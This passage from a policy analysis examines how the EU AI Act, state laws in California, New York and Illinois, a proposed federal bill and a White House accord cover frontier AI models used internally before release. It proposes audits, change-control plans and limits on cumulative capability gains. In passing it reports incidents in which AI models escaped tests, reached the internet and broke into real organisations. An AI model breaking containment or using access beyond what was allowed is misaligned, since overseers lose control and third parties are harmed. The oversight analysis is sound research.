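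| Only staff in San Francisco use the agent, but engineers in Dublin use its results | The Act applies because someone uses the output in the EU | No duties for the model before release |
| Staff in San Francisco use the agent and nothing reaches the EU | Probably outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Researchers train a small model only to study deception | Exempt as scientific research | Exempt |
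| Testers run a research model in a sandbox and nobody uses it for other work | Probably exempt as testing, unless the test counts as real-world testing | Exempt |
| Testers run an early version of a model that the company later sells in the EU | The model's duties include this period | Exempt as testing |

In the third case, even Pistillo's interpretation would give the EU little power over a US developer that kept an agent away from its European staff. It is also unclear how courts will interpret the phrases "in the Union" and "on the Union market".

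### Duties that start with pre-training

The Commission takes a broad view of the last case in the table. In September 2026 it stated that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The law firm Arnold & Porter had already described the same view in *Generally Speaking* (2025) and applied it to providers' other duties, such as documentation and respect for copyright.

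This seems to contradict Article 2(8), which exempts development before a model reaches the market. Pistillo suggests reconciling the two by separating which models the Act covers from which periods its duties cover. If a company sells a model in the EU, the Act covers the model, and the company must be able to show that it managed the risks throughout development. If the company never sells the model or puts it into service, the Act may never cover it.

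This interpretation fits the text but creates a timing problem. Suppose pre-training starts in January, staff begin using the model in June, and the company releases it in the EU in December. If internal use doesn't count, the company learns for certain only in December that it had duties in January. A company that intends to sell the model will comply from the start. One that cancels the release in November could argue that it never had any duties, although the model was just as dangerous in the meantime.

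The Act has one duty that can arise early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2025). Providers can often tell in advance from the planned compute that a model will exceed the threshold. After notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model doesn't pose such risks despite the compute used to train it.

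The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives more detail about the period before release. Companies that sign it promise to develop a model further or use it only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also report serious incidents throughout the lifecycle. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and signatories must describe any use of a model in developing or evaluating other models.

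Most of these details reach the Commission late. Kwon and Casper point out that the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. The code also lets each company set its own levels of acceptable risk, so a company might treat internal use as less risky and apply weaker safeguards.

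OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Euronews (2026) reports that most other leading Western developers have too, but that Meta has not. The code is guidance on complying with the Act, so it can't bring more models under the Act.

### The first enforcement cases

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

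The first cases concern the test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a conference in Dublin on 14 October that the office had started enforcing the rules.

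Virkkunen had described the wider set of requests five days earlier. They went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). They cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. That last question is about containment during testing, so the Commission evidently thinks it can at least ask about the period before release.

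Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the break-ins affected any EU-based organisations.

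Although the Act exempts research, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory fits the Commission's view that duties start with pre-training. It is strongest for models that the companies later sold, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and weakest for OpenAI's research model. To act over the research model, the Commission would probably have to show that OpenAI had put it into service, and that either this happened in the EU or someone used the model's output there. A break-in at a European company might count as output used in the EU, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of "used".

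There is already some evidence of how the Commission interprets the duty to report incidents. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act after models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the Commission thinks the Act required a report, it must believe that at least some duties apply during testing. No court has ruled on this, and the companies have another possible defence, because the known incidents began before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

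Experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers reach before release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the office can get access to models, evaluate them independently, require safeguards and restrict or recall dangerous ones. He thinks it mainly needs political support, money and expertise. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no clear consensus on whether the powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around market entry.

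The available penalties support Gori's concern. A recall achieves nothing if no customer has the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another, and OpenAI had already stopped using its research model. Pandit would rather have regulators specify preventive measures, such as restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such a rule would restrict affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues proposed, and could work on an unreleased model. A fine could also affect a company that had released nothing, but only if the Act applied to it.

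Legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by extending the wording on "putting into service" to general-purpose models, or by requiring safe containment during testing. The Commission sees no need for new safeguards. A spokesperson, asked about Amodei's call to slow AI development, told reporters that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security. That may prove true, but the Commission will first have to establish that the law applies before release.

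### How California and New York treat internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid much of this argument by treating release and internal use separately. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a limited release to vetted customers counts as deployment, but giving the model to the company's own engineers does not. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model.

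The provisions above do not cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper identify several duties that do, in nearly identical sections of the two statutes. These duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning frontier developers whose revenue exceeds the laws' threshold.

The company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months it must send state officials a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. If it reports a critical safety incident, it must note whether the incident involved internal use.

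Suppose a company uses a model internally for nine months before selling it. California would normally receive three confidential summaries, while the public would get no report on the model until its release. Under the narrow reading of the EU AI Act, the Commission might receive nothing about the model in that period unless it caused a serious incident. California's law is less demanding than the EU's in many ways, but it gives officials a clearer right to information about internal use.

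California's law allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's allows 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on the investigation. New York has no equivalent whistleblower protection.

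New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, so the duty can begin before training. They must renew the registration every two years. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a company that keeps a model elsewhere might avoid it. California has no such requirement. Its SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

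These duties are mostly about information. Neither state requires a company to get permission before staff use a model, and neither sets a level of risk at which internal use must stop. A company could describe a serious danger in its quarterly summary and keep using the model. The laws also don't define "extensively", so each company has some freedom to decide when its internal use is large enough to require a review.

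### Illinois, Congress and the White House

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but goes further on outside checks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Because the audits are annual rather than tied to releases, an outsider has a reason to visit a company even in a year when it releases nothing.

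The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would grant stronger powers but leave a larger gap. The bill was introduced in September 2025 and has not become law. It would direct the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as scheming and loss of human control. Anyone who develops such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part in the evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

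The bill would also prohibit a developer from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as releasing the system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper consider a company that trains a system with 10^26 operations and uses it only to automate its own research. That company would arguably have to take part in the programme, since its research serves interstate commerce. If it refused, the government could not use the deployment ban to enforce the duty, because the system never leaves the company's custody.

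This is an odd result for a bill concerned with scheming and loss of control. Congress could fix much of the problem with a small change, either applying the ban to extensive internal use as well or adding a separate penalty for refusing to take part.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

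The accord applies to the company rather than to a particular model, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, so it doesn't depend on a definition of deployment. Its auditors could in principle examine training and internal use. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them risks damage to its reputation and its relations with the government, but not a statutory fine.

The table compares the main requirements at each stage. Duties in the state laws apply to large frontier developers unless the table says otherwise.

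| Instrument | Before or during training | During internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | Notify the Commission of a model that meets the systemic-risk threshold; in the Commission's view, manage risks from the start of pre-training | Manage risks and report serious incidents, if the Act covers the model | Manage risks and, under the code, submit a detailed model report; the AI Office can seek a restriction or recall |
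| California SB 53 | No approval needed to start a run | Review risks before extensive use, send confidential summaries every three months, and report critical incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers publish a transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register before developing a frontier model in the state | Much the same as California, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Publish a transparency report |
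| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Annual independent audit of the developer, from 2028 | The same audit | The same audit |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Take part in federal evaluations and provide code, data and weights on request | The same, but the deployment ban does not apply | No deployment without compliance |
| White House accord, voluntary | Safety team and outside auditors by the end of 2026 | The same, with minimum standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | The same |

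## Can duties be tied to changes that happen gradually and out of sight?

A public release has a date, and outsiders notice it. Customers complain about the new model, researchers test it and competitors study it. If a company fine-tunes an internal agent overnight, gives it a new tool or lets another 200 engineers use it, nobody outside the company sees the change. This is a serious practical problem for every alternative to a release-based rule, which may cover too little but applies at a time a regulator can identify.

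### Moving targets and unknown systems

The first of two gaps Kwon and Casper identify is that laws require checks at fixed points, while internal systems keep changing. Companies have to keep a public product fairly stable because customers build software on it, but they have no such reason to keep an internal agent stable. They can train it on their own code, which makes it better at navigating their systems, connect it to other agents, or copy it into several variants that then develop separately. Staff may also start by experimenting with an agent and gradually come to rely on it, so that no particular day counts as its deployment.

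The second gap is that regulators must know a system exists before they can ask about it. They need to know its training compute, abilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but they often can't demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. If a company ignored the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, it could run a very capable system internally for years, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower or when the company released it.

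This second gap is more of a problem for finding systems than for finding companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so an official could easily write to all of them. But the official still wouldn't know if one of them had given an agent control over its training runs the week before.

### Ten small improvements

Suppose a company tests an internal coding agent in January, and the agent succeeds at 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The company then makes one change a week for ten weeks, such as a better search tool, more time to reason or further fine-tuning. Each change raises the success rate by 5% of its current value. The first takes it from 40% to 42%, which hardly seems worth reporting. After all ten, the rate is

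40% × 1.05^10 ≈ 40% × 1.63 ≈ 65%.

The agent now succeeds 63% more often than it did in January, although no single change added much more than three percentage points.

The company might not notice the individual steps. If testers give each version 200 independent attempts, the success rates of two equally able versions can easily differ by five percentage points through luck. Testers would need about 9,500 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 40% to 42% at the usual 5% significance level. But 200 attempts with each would make the difference between the first version and the last obvious.

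Real changes don't compound this neatly. Two tools might fix the same failures, so together they help less than the calculation suggests. Or an attack might require both tools, so testing each one alone would show no improvement.

### Dates, events and the company's own judgement

Existing rules use three kinds of trigger for a new assessment or report. The table applies them to the ten weekly changes.

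| Trigger | Example | Effect on the ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Summaries of internal risks every three months in California and New York | All ten can fall between two summaries |
| A listed event | Changes in training compute, inference compute or affordances under the EU's voluntary code | Some would lead to a quick test, if the company set its trigger points low enough |
| The company's own test | Whether a model is "substantially modified" under the two state laws | None may count if the company compares each version only with the previous one |

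Even fixed dates, which leave the least room for dispute, are flexible. The California statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer replace the three-month interval between summaries with "another reasonable schedule" of its choice. Under New York's amended RAISE Act, the regulator has to agree to a different schedule. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act, suggests that large developers consider negotiating for less frequent summaries. Under both laws, the summaries cover "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that hasn't reassessed its agent may have nothing new to report.

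Three months is also a long time in an emergency. At OpenAI, the agents returned to the internet in July, less than two weeks after the June alert about their message board.

Event-based triggers work better for sudden changes, such as a new internet connection. Under the EU code, companies choose their own trigger points for quick tests, but they must describe and justify them in the safety framework they send to the AI Office, so the European Commission can see whether they are set too high. As a backup, the code also requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. But that requirement covers only models on the market, so it leaves out an agent that a company keeps for itself.

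Any testing schedule, whether tied to dates or to events, assumes that warning signs will appear early enough for the next test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that nobody can predict how much warning there will be, or whether there will be any. They would require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. They also think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of their rule could immediately halt a great deal of work.

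### "Extensive" use and "material" changes

California and New York don't define the "extensive" internal use that should lead a large developer to review its safeguards. Suppose 30 of a company's 2,000 employees use a new agent, which writes 40% of the code for the next model. This is a small trial if use is measured by the share of staff, 1.5%, but very extensive use if it is measured by how much the company relies on the agent. A company could choose the first measure in good faith and never have to review its safeguards.

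The state laws handle changes to a model similarly. A developer must explain in its published framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to require a new public report. Outsiders can criticise a bad definition, and a company must not make materially false statements about following its framework. But a company could define a substantial change as one that raises a test score by more than 10% over the previous version. It could then make all ten changes in the example and follow its framework without disclosing any of them.

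The EU code does somewhat better, because it requires a new assessment when the company's case for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Kwon and Casper warn that a company could still treat each change as immaterial in isolation. The AI Office could reasonably reply that the test is whether the original case still holds after all the changes combined. A case that relied on a 40% success rate would probably no longer hold if the rate rose to 65%. But the office can make this argument only if it knows the scores.

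Regulators could supply some of the missing definitions. DWT notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act as needed, while the agency in charge of California's law lacks such broad power. New York could therefore define "extensively" without a new statute.

Kwon and Casper discuss two kinds of definition. A functional definition would depend on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards than usual. These criteria bear directly on the danger, but a regulator would have trouble checking them. A mechanical definition might require the company to comply once a system has used a set amount of inference compute in total. Compute is easier to verify and harder to manipulate, but an agent could use a great deal of it on harmless work, or very little on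 an attack. New York could use both definitions, so that meeting either one would trigger the duties.

### Registering developers

New York's registration requirement deals with the simplest part of the information gap. A large developer must give the state its business names, addresses, certain owners and contacts, and must renew the filing early if ownership or other important details change. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed.

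Officials learn from this whom to ask, but not which systems a company runs or how capable they are. They would learn more from a register of internal systems, though someone would have to decide which changes to a system require a new entry.

The cost to developers is low. They pay a share of the oversight office's expenses, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to have to register, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

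The state also needs people to read what it receives. Spangler reported in September that New York's AI oversight office had just made its first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

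### Limits on cumulative change

A regulator could require companies to compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the previous week's version. If the limit were a 20% relative increase in the success rate, the agent in the example would be about 16% above its January level after three changes and 22% above it after four, so the fourth change would require a new assessment. Testers would also need only about 520 attempts with each version to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

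Such a limit catches slow improvement only in the abilities that are tested. It also does little to account for access, because an agent can become much more dangerous when it gets a password without becoming any better at hacking. A company could also restart the count by copying a system and calling the copy new, unless copies inherit the original's total. Barnett and Thiergart advise tracking every input that could raise capability, including data quality and training methods as well as compute, which would help to show where untested abilities might appear.

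The number of full assessments depends on how often a company makes changes. With one change a week, the 20% limit would require 13 a year for a single agent. A company with 20 variants that change separately would need 260. It would need a less demanding assessment for most variants, or a higher limit for agents with little access.

### Auditors with continuing access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how independent auditors could follow a company over time. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal systems, security and decision-making, with access to confidential material such as training processes, compute allocation and staff interviews.

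They accept that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would therefore state the conditions it depends on, and would lapse automatically if an important one stopped holding. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor for fast changes, such as altered settings. For the coding agent, a finding might hold only while the agent has no internet access and scores below 48% on the hacking tasks. If either condition failed, the company could no longer rely on the audit.

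The most complete answer to constant change is to tie duties to dates and events and add monitoring that doesn't wait for the company to report. This approach is less reliable against a company that wants to mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. What monitoring software detects also has to reach someone who will act on it. Evidence of Anthropic's January 2026 incident sat in the company's own records for about seven months before anyone found it.

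The main drawbacks of audits are that they expose trade secrets and require qualified auditors, who may be scarce. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord have only until 31 December 2026.

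Companies hiring auditors this quickly may choose undemanding ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

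### Protecting whistleblowers

Managers may call an agent's use "limited" when half the company depends on it, and outsiders could hardly learn this except from an employee. Kwon and Casper regard whistleblower protection as essential for enforcing any of these rules.

Whistleblowing works best when someone recognises that something is wrong. Ten routine improvements may not look like misconduct, particularly if a different team makes each one. California's protections for AI developers' staff also cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who connects an agent to a new tool might not qualify. Late amendments removed contractors from the protections, according to a California Legislature floor analysis (2025). This is a significant omission because contractors sometimes run the tests. Irregular, for example,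 built the exercises in which several companies' models attacked real organisations.

The state spends little, since it mainly needs a secure channel and people to investigate employees' reports. The employee bears most of the burden and may lose a career despite the legal protection. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter judged existing protections too limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel, with anonymous communication and deadlines for replies.

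### Changes approved in advance

Medical software raises a similar problem. A manufacturer may want to retrain a program that reads X-rays whenever it obtains scans from a new machine, but reviewing the whole product each time would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes as planned without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally requires another review.

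A plan for the internal coding agent might look like this:

| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Weekly fine-tuning on its own code | Repeat the standard tests and log the scores |
| A new read-only tool inside the sandbox | Log it |
| More than twice the original inference compute | Carry out a quick assessment first |
| Internet access, or write access to training or monitoring software | Get new approval |
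| A total gain of more than 20% on the hacking tasks | Stop and carry out a full assessment |

Under the plan, the company and the regulator agree on a list beforehand, which avoids most arguments about what is "material". An auditor or whistleblower could then identify a breach by comparing the agent's logs with the list. Routine work could continue without delay, which answers much of the complaint that oversight of internal use would stop research.

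A plan doesn't reveal secret changes by itself, and it can't prevent harm from a permitted change that has an unexpected effect. The second weakness is greater for AI agents than for most medical software. A program that reads X-rays has one intended use, and the manufacturer can check its answers against confirmed diagnoses. A general-purpose agent has thousands of uses, and training it further for one may also make it better at others that nobody listed. Plans would therefore work better for limiting access and compute than for predicting abilities.

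They would also require a regulator with the expertise to approve them and the legal power to refuse, which the California and New York laws don't provide for internal use. The EU code already requires companies to provide some of the information. A company's report on a model must outline the techniques it intends to use on the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. But the code doesn't require the company to get the AI Office's approval for those changes.

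Any of these remedies also needs a penalty that a large company would care about. Kwon and Casper's options include fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing products until the company shows that its internal use complies. Regulators can easily see a product release, so the ban would help them enforce duties they can't easily observe. It would put strong pressure on a company that depends on selling its newest models, but little on one that intends to keep them to itself.
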